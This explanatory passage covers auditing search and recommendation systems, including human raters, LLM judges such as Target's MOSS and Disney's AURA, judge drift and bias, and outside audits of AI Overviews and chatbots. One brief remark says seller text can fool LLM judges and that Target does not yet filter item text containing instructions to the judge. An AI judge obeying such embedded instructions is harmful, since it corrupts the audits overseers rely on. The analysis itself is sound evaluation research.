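In December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer that Google's first result for "did the holocaust happen" was a denial page on Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website. She found it by typing in queries and reading the results. Google published no click data for these searches, so outsiders can't tell whether its engagement metrics had shown anything unusual. They may not have, since a click from a curious or appalled reader looks the same as any other.

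Google changed its ranking later that month and its rater guidelines in March 2017. Raters now had to flag results as "Upsetting-Offensive" if, for example, they promoted hatred against a group, even when the page was what the searcher wanted. One example in the guidelines was a Holocaust denial page. In April, Google said that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content.

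Google could use the flag to count such results, check whether a proposed ranking reduced them, and collect training examples. But a rater's flag did not itself demote a page, and the new instructions can't have caused the December ranking change, which came before them.

Even with the instructions, raters could judge only the queries in their sample. At a rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 5,000 queries would contain about 12 with such results, with a margin of error of about 7. That would be enough to show that a problem existed but too few to measure it well, and the sample would be very unlikely to include the Holocaust question.

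The 2025 guidelines have no separate section on this flag, but they keep a related principle that hateful results are appropriate only if the wording of the query makes clear that the person wants them and the query has no other reasonable interpretation. A question about whether the Holocaust happened doesn't meet that condition.

### When ratings also train the ranker

Raters' scores affect Google's rankings indirectly. A rater who marks down a page doesn't move that page, and Google (2023) says that scores "don't directly influence ranking". But the 2025 guidelines say Google also uses ratings as examples to improve its search engine, and a document published by the U.S. Department of Justice lists raters' labels among the data from which Google derives most of its ranking signals.

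The parties in the antitrust trial argued about how far Bing was behind Google. Google's expert, Edward Fox, had Google retrain six ranking components on the smaller amount of user data Bing was thought to have. Google's IS score fell by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. Bing was 3.924 points behind in Google's ratings, so Fox concluded that the difference in user data explained only about 3% of the gap.

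Oard argued that the gap was exaggerated, partly because Google was "teaching to the test". All six of Google's components had learned from rating data as well as user data. Bing's components could not have learned from IS ratings, because the measure is private to Google. Oard compared this to an American and a British driving school, whose students would each do better on their own country's test even if they were equally good drivers.

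A quality audit can miss errors that its raters share with the ranker. If raters tend to overrate pages that look official, a ranker trained on their grades will too, and the same raters are likely to miss the error even on hidden test queries. To find it, an audit needs judges who don't share the habit, or a standard that makes raters check something other than appearance.

The choice of device may also have favoured Google. Raters saw all the results in a mobile layout, although about a third of the queries came from desktop computers, where Bing had invested in richer features. Oard quotes the line "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing" from a 2020 Google document. Another Google document describes a test in which Google copied Bing's results without giving Bing the user's location, which made Google look much better.

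Fox testified that Google had decided years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile, so he had no desktop figure. He had also reported that Google had since fixed its problems with copying Bing's pages. Oard replied that other copying problems were possible, but he had no estimate of their effect on the score (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, afternoon transcript). Google's lawyer also presented a 2014 Microsoft test in which Bing did much worse than Google on phones. That is good evidence of a gap on mobile but not on desktop, where the same court (2024) later found Bing "nearly on par with Google".

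Oard's warning is sound, but nobody measured how much teaching to the test had inflated Google's lead. He told the judge he doubted that all the measurement errors together would halve the gap. Half the gap would still be 17 times the drop in Fox's experiment, so Oard's case against Fox relied more on benefits of user data that the experiment couldn't measure. Google still stood by Fox's result in its 2024 filing. To settle the question of bias, Oard suggested that Google and Bing each rate both search engines and compare the ratings.

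### GOV.UK's scheduled tests

A much smaller organisation can also test its search engine against judged queries. GOV.UK, the British government's website, describes its system in *search-api-v2-beta-features*, a technical page last updated in January 2026. It uses three sets of queries, each matched with pages that ought to appear:

| Set | Where the judgements come from | Original schedule |
|---|---|---|
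| Clickstream | Grades from 0 to 3, based on how many clicks each page gets | Daily |
| Binary | Pages that user behaviour marks as a perfect match | Daily, plus four times each weekday |
| Explicit | The search team's own choice of top result | Daily |

The team mainly tracks whether the right page is in the top three results for the binary set, and NDCG over the top ten for the clickstream set. Automatic alerts warn of unexpected drops. The team builds new sets each month and also keeps testing against the previous month's, so it can tell a change in the search engine from a change in the test sets.

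These tests should quickly catch a faulty update that makes the right page disappear. They are worse at catching an error that was there all along, because every set except the explicit one comes from clicks, and position bias can give an outdated page a high grade just because it ranks first.

### Old labels and the wrong raters

A grade can become wrong when the facts or the meaning of the query change. A passport page that deserved full marks in March may show the wrong fee in April. Oard's example of a query changing meaning was "nice pictures", which normally means attractive photographs but meant something else on the day of a terrorist attack in Nice. Raters may see a query two weeks after it was entered, when they no longer remember what was in the news or can't ignore what has happened since. Google acknowledges in an internal document that raters undervalue fresh results for this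 reason.

Other Google documents say that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge popularity. Raters are also all adults, and may not know the slang some children use when they search. Hiring more raters from the same pool doesn't correct a misunderstanding they share. A team can send medical queries to pharmacists and ask teenagers about teenage slang, but it first has to recognise which queries need these people's help.

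### The cost to raters

Some of the material that audits most need to find is harmful to look at. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Most search raters see far less violence and abuse than moderators do, but an audit aimed at rare harms exposes them to more of it. Risk-weighted sampling deliberately gives raters more violating posts to label, and having three people grade each post triples the number of times someone has to look at it.

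Employers can blur images until a rater chooses to see them, limit the time anyone spends on disturbing material and let people refuse it. They can also stop collecting grades for an item once the answer is clear. Google tells raters in its guidelines not to visit a page that triggers a malware warning. This protects raters, but auditors then need another way to record how dangerous the page is.

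## Using language models as judges for continuous audits

An LLM judge is a language model that grades results in place of a human rater. It can grade thousands of results every few hours at little cost, and it spares people from looking at disturbing material. A company can therefore audit continuously, but it needs to know how often the judge misses a bad result or flags a good one.

### How Target's monitor works

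MOSS, the monitor that found faulty related items and bundles at Target, has been running for over six months. As Nesen and colleagues describe it, every four hours MOSS samples products in proportion to their traffic, with a minimum chance of selection for long-tail items, retrieves the site's recommendations for each one, and sends the judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a prompt written for the task. For substitutes, the prompt explains what makes a good substitute and lists the titles of the product and the recommended items. The judge returns a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each item, followed by its reasons.

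A score of 3 or lower raises an alert. The judge then gets a second prompt with the low score and the reasons for it, and names the most likely cause, such as a wrong category, a misread intent, bad data or a mistake by the judge. People review the alerts and look for patterns. In one run the judge scored 1,773 pairs of products, and 28.4% of them (about 500) raised alerts. Six runs of that size each day would produce about 3,000 alerts, so sorting them by cause matters.

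MOSS also looks for drift by comparing each run with earlier ones, separately for each type of recommendation. It warns staff if the average score is at least 1.5 points below the past week's average, or if the alert rate is at least 15 percentage points higher. A slower check compares the past week with the past 30 days and warns if the score falls by 1 point or the alert rate rises by 10 percentage points. These checks can catch a change in the judge or a broad decline, but they would miss a narrow one. If a defect cut the scores of 5% of pairs from 7 to 1, the average would fall by 0.3 points and the alert rate would rise by 5 percentage points, too little to trigger either check. Reviewers would have to spot that defect from the individual alerts.

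### How well the judge matches people

Nesen and colleagues tested the judge on 498 pairs of products, split equally among related items, bundles and substitutes. Two reviewers independently marked each pair as acceptable or bad without seeing the judge's scores, and a third settled disagreements. In the final labels, 87 pairs (17.5%) were bad. The first two reviewers agreed on 85.3% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. The judge agreed with each of them about as often (84.5% and 84.3%), although it had only product titles and they had full descriptions.

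The researchers also compared the judge with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent products so that similar products get similar numbers. A simple monitor can flag any pair whose embeddings are too far apart. Target's own embeddings, which it trains partly on shoppers' behaviour, covered 421 of the pairs, 77 of them bad:

| Method | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | AUC |
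|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, original prompt | 75.3% | 57.4% | 12.6% | 0.871 |
| o3, deployed prompt | 58.4% | 52.9% | 11.7% | 0.829 |
| Target's embeddings | 63.6% | 45.8% | 16.9% | 0.794 |
| SBERT, a public embedding model | 55.8% | 46.2% | 14.5% | 0.760 |

Recall is the share of bad pairs that a method flags, precision is the share of flagged pairs that are bad, and the false-positive rate is the share of good pairs that the method flags. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random bad pair worse than a random good one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

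The language model judge's advantage over embeddings depends on the task. For related items, Target's embeddings caught as many bad pairs as o3 with the original prompt and raised fewer false alarms. For substitutes, o3 caught 74% of the bad pairs, compared with 47% for the embeddings. Similarity is also a poor way to judge bundles, since a torch and batteries belong together but aren't alike.

o3 did even better on search. With the same alert threshold, it caught 91.4% of the bad results among 466 query-product pairs, with a precision of 76.2%. But 39.9% of those pairs were bad, which makes high precision easier to reach. From these figures, we can calculate that o3 wrongly flagged about 19% of the good results, a higher rate than for recommendations. The test used only 21 queries, all popular, so it provides little evidence about rare searches.

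### Why Target deployed the lower-scoring prompt

The deployed prompt caught 45 of the 77 bad pairs and the original caught 58. Nesen and colleagues give three reasons for using it anyway. Software could read the answers more reliably, the number of alerts fell to a level that reviewers could handle, and precision improved from 67.4% to 75.7% on related items, which make up most of what MOSS checks. (These two precision figures use alert thresholds tuned to related items.)

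The new prompt did much worse on substitutes, where recall halved from 63.2% to 31.6%. Across all three types, it raised about 85 alerts, compared with 101 for the original, and 13 of the 16 lost alerts would have been correct. Reviewers had less to read on this benchmark mainly because the judge missed more defects. If they had read a random 85 of the original prompt's alerts, they would have found about 49 bad pairs, four more than the new prompt found.

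Target had good reason to reduce its alerts, since alerts that nobody has time to read are useless. But a team that tunes a prompt to produce fewer alerts should check which ones have disappeared.

### Most alerts are false when defects are rare

Precision depends on how common defects are, as well as on the judge. This table applies the original prompt's recall and false-positive rate to 10,000 pairs:

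| Share of pairs that are bad | Bad pairs flagged | Good pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,355 | 1,033 | 57% |
| 2% | 151 | 1,235 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 15 | 1,257 | 1% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. When 2% of pairs are bad, reviewers must read about nine alerts to find one real defect, and when 0.2% are bad, they must read about 84. Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising recall does. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of good pairs, precision would be 61% when 2% of pairs are bad.

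Target's experts found 98 of 116 alerts worth acting on, even though only 65 met the strict definition of a bad pair. That success rate comes from a benchmark with many bad pairs and would not hold for a rare failure. Looking for clusters of similar alerts makes a long list more useful, because a fault in one data source produces many of them. But false alarms can also cluster, for instance when a brand gives its products vague titles.

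### Correcting the measured defect rate

To estimate how common a defect is, a team needs to correct the judge's alert rate for the judge's mistakes. The formula is the same one used to correct for labelling mistakes in prevalence audits: (alert rate − f) ÷ (r − f), where r is the judge's recall and f is its false-positive rate. In Target's run of 1,773 pairs, the deployed prompt gave an alert rate of 28.4%, so the corrected rate is (0.284 − 0.117) ÷ (0.584 − 0.117) = 36%. The corrected rate is higher because the bad pairs the judge missed outnumber the good pairs it flagged.

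The corrected figure is also much less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that allows for the fact that r and f are themselves estimates from a limited set of human labels. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − d)² × f(1 − f)/g + d² × r(1 − r)/b] ÷ (r − f)

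In this formula, a is the alert rate, n is the number of pairs judged, d is the corrected defect rate, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad pairs that people labelled. For Target's run, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way. Treating every alert as correct would give a margin of only 2 points, but the estimated defect rate would be wrong.

For rare defects, correcting for the judge's errors can take more human labour than it saves. Suppose 2% of pairs are bad and the team uses the original prompt. With Target's 344 good labelled pairs, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points even if the judge graded an unlimited number of pairs, so the team couldn't distinguish 2% from zero. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 10,000 labelled good pairs, while people could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 750 random pairs. With a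 false-positive rate this high, an LLM judge is better at finding examples of a rare defect than at measuring how common it is.

The formula assumes that r and f are the same in the audit as in the labelled set. Dobi and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if widely seen or high-risk posts are harder to judge, and they recommend drawing the labelled set with the same sampling method as the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close, because it divides by the difference between them.

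A judge that misses most defects can also make a system look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested LLM judging on AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The judge found about a fifth of the known defect patterns and reported no defects in one dataset. A near-zero alert rate is reassuring only if the team has checked that the judge recognises the relevant defects.

### Disney's AURA

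MOSS grades individual pairs of items, whereas AURA, a system from the Walt Disney Company, evaluates whole sessions on two streaming platforms (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, *AURA*, 2026). A cheap model first reads the log of each session and labels it good or bad, with reasons. AURA then sorts the bad sessions into types of failure and merges types that overlap. A stronger model studies a sample from each large category and suggests a cause, then checks those findings against the sessions in a separate step.

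The researchers first let the model invent its own categories, which on one platform produced more than 30 overlapping ones. A fixed list of 13 worked better. These are the results of one run on each platform:

| | Platform A (family-oriented) | Platform B (general audience) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 96,801 | 101,594 |
| Sessions judged bad | 18,901 | 4,154 |
| Bad sessions with the wrong genre | 48.3% | 46.0% |
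| Bad sessions with age-inappropriate suggestions | 2.8% (533) | 1.8% (76) |
| Total cost | $349 | $253 |

The platforms use different prompts for the first verdict, so their counts of bad sessions don't show which serves viewers better. Judging cost about a third of a cent per session and made up over 90% of the total cost. AURA traced many of Platform A's failures to a ranker that favoured globally popular titles, and Platform B's age-inappropriate suggestions to weak filtering.

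AURA bases its severity ratings on how many sessions a failure affects, so it rated age-inappropriate suggestions as medium on one platform and low on the other. The researchers acknowledge that frequency is not the same as harm, and a separate rule keeps safety-related categories in the report however rare they are. On Platform B, a cutoff of 5% of the bad sessions would have dropped age-inappropriate suggestions from the report.

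The judge's verdicts also rely partly on engagement logs, which makes AURA less independent than an audit based only on content. No human audit has yet confirmed those verdicts. The researchers had three other models check about 200 verdicts per platform, and the majority vote matched the judge's verdict in 96.0% of cases on Platform A and 87.6% on Platform B. One of those models came from the same Gemini family as the judge, which could have inflated the agreement.

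Engineers get involved when AURA proposes changes to the recommender's code. They can read the sessions behind each finding, and can override or dismiss it. AURA can read production data but not change it, it writes its code in a separate copy, and a named engineer takes responsibility for any change that goes live. Software also checks that the sessions and files AURA cites exist, because the findings from an early run contained 904 made-up session identifiers.

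AURA proposed two fixes for the genre mismatches on Platform B. In offline tests, neither improved the ranking for the 1,911 affected sessions, so the diagnosis remains unproven. The tests might have missed a real improvement, since some of their metrics measure how well the ranker predicts clicks.

### When the judge changes

Companies often rent their judge from a provider that can replace the underlying model without telling them. Target's judge, o3, dates from April 2025. Much stronger models are now available, but Target would have to test its prompt again before moving to one. When Nesen and colleagues switched GPT-5 from the original prompt to the one Target deployed, its AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.668.

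A prompt can stop working even when the new model is the direct successor of the old one. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran two fixed prompts on 23 models from six families. One prompt, UMBRELA, is an open version of Microsoft's method at Bing and asks directly for a grade from 0 to 3. The other, EXAM, asks how well a passage answers a list of questions and derives the grade from the answers. This table shows how often some of the models gave exactly the same grade as human assessors on queries from TREC 2019:

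| Upgrade | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 47.6% → 46.7% | 52.2% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Llama 3-8B to 3.1-8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

Three repeat runs of each Gemini Flash model gave almost identical results, so random variation doesn't explain its changes.

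Even an upgrade that helps on average can make some correct grades wrong. Upgrading Gemini Flash Lite from version 3.1 to 3.5 raised its accuracy with UMBRELA, but 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. For the upgrade to GPT-5 mini, which lowered accuracy by 20 to 22 points, the figure was 28.0%. This must be a share of all grades, so the new model got wrong nearly half of what the old one had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that would lower overall accuracy by at most about 16 points.

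Some of this loss may have occurred because the model graded more strictly or more leniently. On the 2019 queries, the correlation between its grades and human grades fell only from 0.609 to 0.557, so GPT-5 mini still put passages in a similar order. A new alert threshold might recover part of the lost accuracy, but a monitor that kept the old one would raise far more or far fewer alerts.

Other errors came from the models' reasoning. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the mistakes that newer Gemini Flash models made on passages an older version had graded correctly. They checked 50 of the classifications by hand. With UMBRELA, the most common mistake (31.3%) was giving too much weight to a single detail. With EXAM, 18.3% of the mistakes were final grades that contradicted the model's own sound reasoning.

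The study covers small, cheap models, not the strongest ones of late 2026, but a company is likely to use cheap models for millions of grades. The practical remedy is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled examples and run the judge on it regularly and before every upgrade. MOSS's drift checks can't replace this, because a fall in scores could come from either the judge or the recommendations.

### When the judge and the ranker make the same mistakes

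Ranking and judging are nearly the same task, since both involve predicting how well a result fits a query. If the same kind of model does both, the judge may approve the ranker's mistakes. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this at Google DeepMind with several rankers and with lists sorted by human grades. These are some of the NDCG scores for the top ten results on TREC 2019:

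| Ranking | Score from human grades | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Re-ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Human grades put the last list well ahead of Gemini's, while the LLM judge ranked Gemini's higher. Balog and colleagues take this as evidence of a substantial bias towards LLM rankers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers built the last list from the human grades, so it does well on them, and any other judge would probably score it lower. The LLM judge also raised the score for plain keyword search by as much as it raised Gemini's, which suggests that general leniency explains part of the result.

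Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, provide clearer evidence. They turned eight ranking models into judges, and each tended to score its own ranking highest, then those of models from the same family, then the rest. A high score for its own ranking is expected, since the same model sorted the list, but the higher scores for models from the same family are harder to dismiss.

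The effect is largest when a ranker uses the judge directly. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) used UMBRELA's grades to re-sort the results of systems that research teams had entered in a TREC contest. This improved the results as measured by human grades. But twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95, close to perfect, on UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 on human grades.

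Some companies already train their rankers on labels generated by language models. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes an App Store ranker trained partly on millions of such labels, and *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a shopping search engine that also learns from them. This is a reasonable way to improve a ranker, but auditing the ranker with the same model would be a mistake. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) recommend reserving one family of models for evaluation, or taking a majority vote of several models and excluding any related to the ranker. They note that some bias may remain, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

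Sellers and website owners write the text that the judge reads. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that an irrelevant passage can get a higher grade if it contains the query's words. Target has not yet added a filter for item text that contains instructions to the judge.

### Whether to replace human raters

The case for replacing human assessors is strongest when the aim is to compare whole systems. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared UMBRELA's grades with those of professional assessors for 77 entries from 19 teams in the same contest. The two sets of grades put the entries in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that the two sets put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Combining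 the model with assessors brought no clear benefit, whether the model discarded passages it judged irrelevant before assessors graded the rest, or assessors saw the model's grades and could change them. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that fully automatic grades can replace manual ones for comparing systems.

Clarke and Dietz reply that weak systems inflate the agreement because they are easy to tell apart from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, so people and the model disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of pairs. Some of that disagreement could be chance, since people had fully graded only 27 queries. But a company choosing between two good rankers has to make the same kind of close comparison.

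Language models agree with human assessors less well on individual grades than on averages. Across five years of TREC data, Meng and colleagues report kappas of 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and human assessors, while the system rankings based on their grades had a τ of 0.85 to 0.95 on one common metric. Errors on single results largely cancel out when a score averages thousands of them, but an auditor looking for one fraudulent helpline needs the individual grade to be right.

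Human raters disagree with each other, and they are not the people who typed the queries. Balog and colleagues recount that Microsoft chose a prompt for Bing by comparing the model's grades with feedback from real searchers. With that prompt, the model matched the feedback much better than third-party raters did. Models can also adapt faster than human raters. *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026) gives three reasons for replacing human labellers in shopping search: they are expensive, inconsistent and slow to adopt new standards.

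More recent tests still show language models and people disagreeing on individual items. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of matching images with text, o3 labelled 6,554 pairs for about $6. The study found o3 close to an extra annotator but not interchangeable with one, and on those pairs it accepted only 65% of the matches an expert accepted. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which LLM labels ranked systems much as human labels did on some metrics but not on others, such as the share of relevant results in the top ten.

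Clarke and Dietz also argue that any automatic judge can become part of a ranker, and that once it does, its scores no longer give an independent check. Better models wouldn't solve this problem. Human grades can lose their independence too, as Google's did when its rankers trained on them, but a company can always collect new grades that no ranker has seen.

This supports using models for most of the grading and human grades as the reference. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the goal of having models decide the cases they can grade with high confidence and sending the rest to people. That isn't enough for rare, serious failures, because a model may grade a convincing fake as genuine with high confidence. People also need to check a random sample of the results that the model passed.

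Human assessors should grade that sample without seeing the model's grades. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's grade first tended to accept it, even when it was clearly wrong. When people must check a model's grades, they suggest inserting wrong grades at random and rewarding the reviewers who catch them.

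## Audits run from outside the company

People outside a company can grade results as well as its own staff can, but they seldom have its logs to sample from. They have to generate results themselves, collect them from users, ask people about their experiences or rely on a law that makes the company open its records. Each method leaves something out:

| Method | Who controls the sample | What the auditor cannot see |
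|---|---|---|
| Scripted queries | The auditor | How often real people get such results, and how personalisation would change them |
| Test accounts | The auditor | Whether anyone real behaves like the account |
| Donated data | The auditor recruits, but users decide whether to take part | What happens to people who decline |
| Panel surveys | The survey organisation | What the system showed, and failures that nobody noticed |
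| Audits with legal access | The auditor, working from the company's records | Anything the company doesn't record or hand over |

### Scripted queries

In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues used scripted queries to check whether Google's AI Overviews match their sources. Every day for 40 days, they collected trending searches from Google's public list. They ran 55,393 searches from a data centre in Virginia, each in a fresh browser with no history. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

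A language model split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the pages its overview cited. It found support for 89.0% of the claims. For 4.1%, a source contradicted the claim or the sources disagreed, and for 7.0%, the retrieved text didn't mention the claim. Some of that 7.0% may have had support on social media pages, which the researchers left out because they are hard to collect automatically. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram made up about 13% of all citations.

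Scripted queries are easy to run and easy for others to repeat, but the choice of queries limits what the audit can find. About half of the queries in this audit were about sports. Only 278 were about health, and 74 of those produced an overview, so the audit provides little evidence on questions such as the dose of a child's painkiller.

### Health answers

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's overviews on health questions in *Does the Citation Matter?* In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had written a grading list for each question, with points for what a good answer should include and penalties for particular mistakes. The language model GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. In a separate test, it had agreed with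 physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other.

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, not false statements. But in 2,065 cases the list included at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. One example is advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

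The researchers later overstate this result when they write that overviews contain inaccurate or misleading information one-fifth of the time. The 22.2% is about 458 overviews, or 13% of the 3,474 they graded. The physicians can't have listed every possible mistake, so the true share could be higher, but the audit doesn't measure it.

The grading standard also matters, because a judge who knows what the dangerous error would be is much more likely to catch it. A general check for factual errors passed 93.4% of the overviews to which it applied. Among the overviews that passed and had a named mistake to avoid, 28% made that mistake.

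The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, but the main results were similar for the shorter questions. The grading lists also suit longer answers than Google gives, which probably lowered its completeness scores. According to Agnoli and colleagues, an earlier audit of baby-care and pregnancy questions, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), found that most overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

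### Why audits of the same summaries disagree

The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the overviews were correct when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% when it used Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that people couldn't verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%.

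Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of SimpleQA, which Google prefers, are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on the original. That largely addresses the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about unrepresentative questions.

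The unrepresentative questions matter most for the headline figure. The Miami Herald reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 570 million searches an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of the answers wrong, so the estimate seems to assume that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If overviews appeared only as often as Xu and colleagues found, the same error rate would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. That figure would also be a guess, because nobody has measured the error rate on a random sample of real searches.

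These three audits also differ widely on how often the cited sources support what the overviews claim:

| Audit | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All the pages the overview cites | 89% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | The passages the links point to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 57% |

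Eight whole pages are more likely to contain support for a claim than one highlighted passage, so part of the gap comes from the method. The last figure also has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%. The table therefore doesn't show that health overviews are worse supported than others.

How well an overview's sources support it is also a poor measure of its accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between this support and the overview's score on the physicians' lists, and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. An overview can repeat a page that is wrong, or give correct advice but link to a page that doesn't contain it.

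### Questions built on propaganda

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

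In an NPR test, AI chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't.

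The chatbots' lead over search engines depends on what counts as a failure. If they debunked three-quarters of the stories and failed completely on 7%, they gave muddled answers on the remaining 18% or so. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story to the French magazine Le Point and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Counting muddled answers as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, above the search engines' 15%. But NPR was lenient with search engines too, since a page of results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood.

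Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and said many of the failed answers still gave useful context. This is a fair objection to using the test to estimate overall accuracy, but a weaker one when the test is designed to find rare, serious failures.

Microsoft no longer shows an AI summary for the searches that failed, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. These fixes help anyone who asks the same questions, but an auditor who repeats the test next year could find a perfect score even if the systems still repeat new propaganda. Outside auditors therefore need to keep some questions private, as Google does with the queries it uses for its own raters.

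### News answers from AI assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with professional judges. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They chose questions that audiences had asked, such as why Justin Trudeau had resigned, and didn't try to make them difficult.

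A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact, added a point of view that wasn't in the source, and gave enough context. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some problem, however small. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%, including misquotation) and context (14%). The assistants differed in revealing ways:

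| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, not counting quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini did worst overall because of its poor sourcing, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%. The last column is a better measure of how often assistants get the news wrong.

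The journalists who judged the answers worked for news organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, and each question asked the assistant to use the judge's own organisation as a source where possible. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison fairer, but the journalists could still be strict with all of them. Project teams rechecked the significant problems, which would remove some false alarms but wouldn't find errors the journalists had missed.

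The results also go out of date quickly. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Asking each question once can also hide how much answers vary. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate but some changed from day to day. Several chatbots gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole country, an error that a reader in Scotland or Wales might easily miss.

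### Test accounts

Scripted queries from a fresh browser reveal little about a personalised feed, so auditors often create test accounts, or "sock puppets", that watch, like and search automatically while software records the recommendations. The auditors know exactly what each account has done, so they can spot errors that would go unnoticed in a real user's data. In one study of TikTok, 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented carried the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

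Auditors can also use test accounts to examine slices that a company may not monitor. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) set accounts to Kyrgyz and ran them on machines in Kyrgyzstan to record what YouTube recommends there. It used each account only once so that one run couldn't affect the next.

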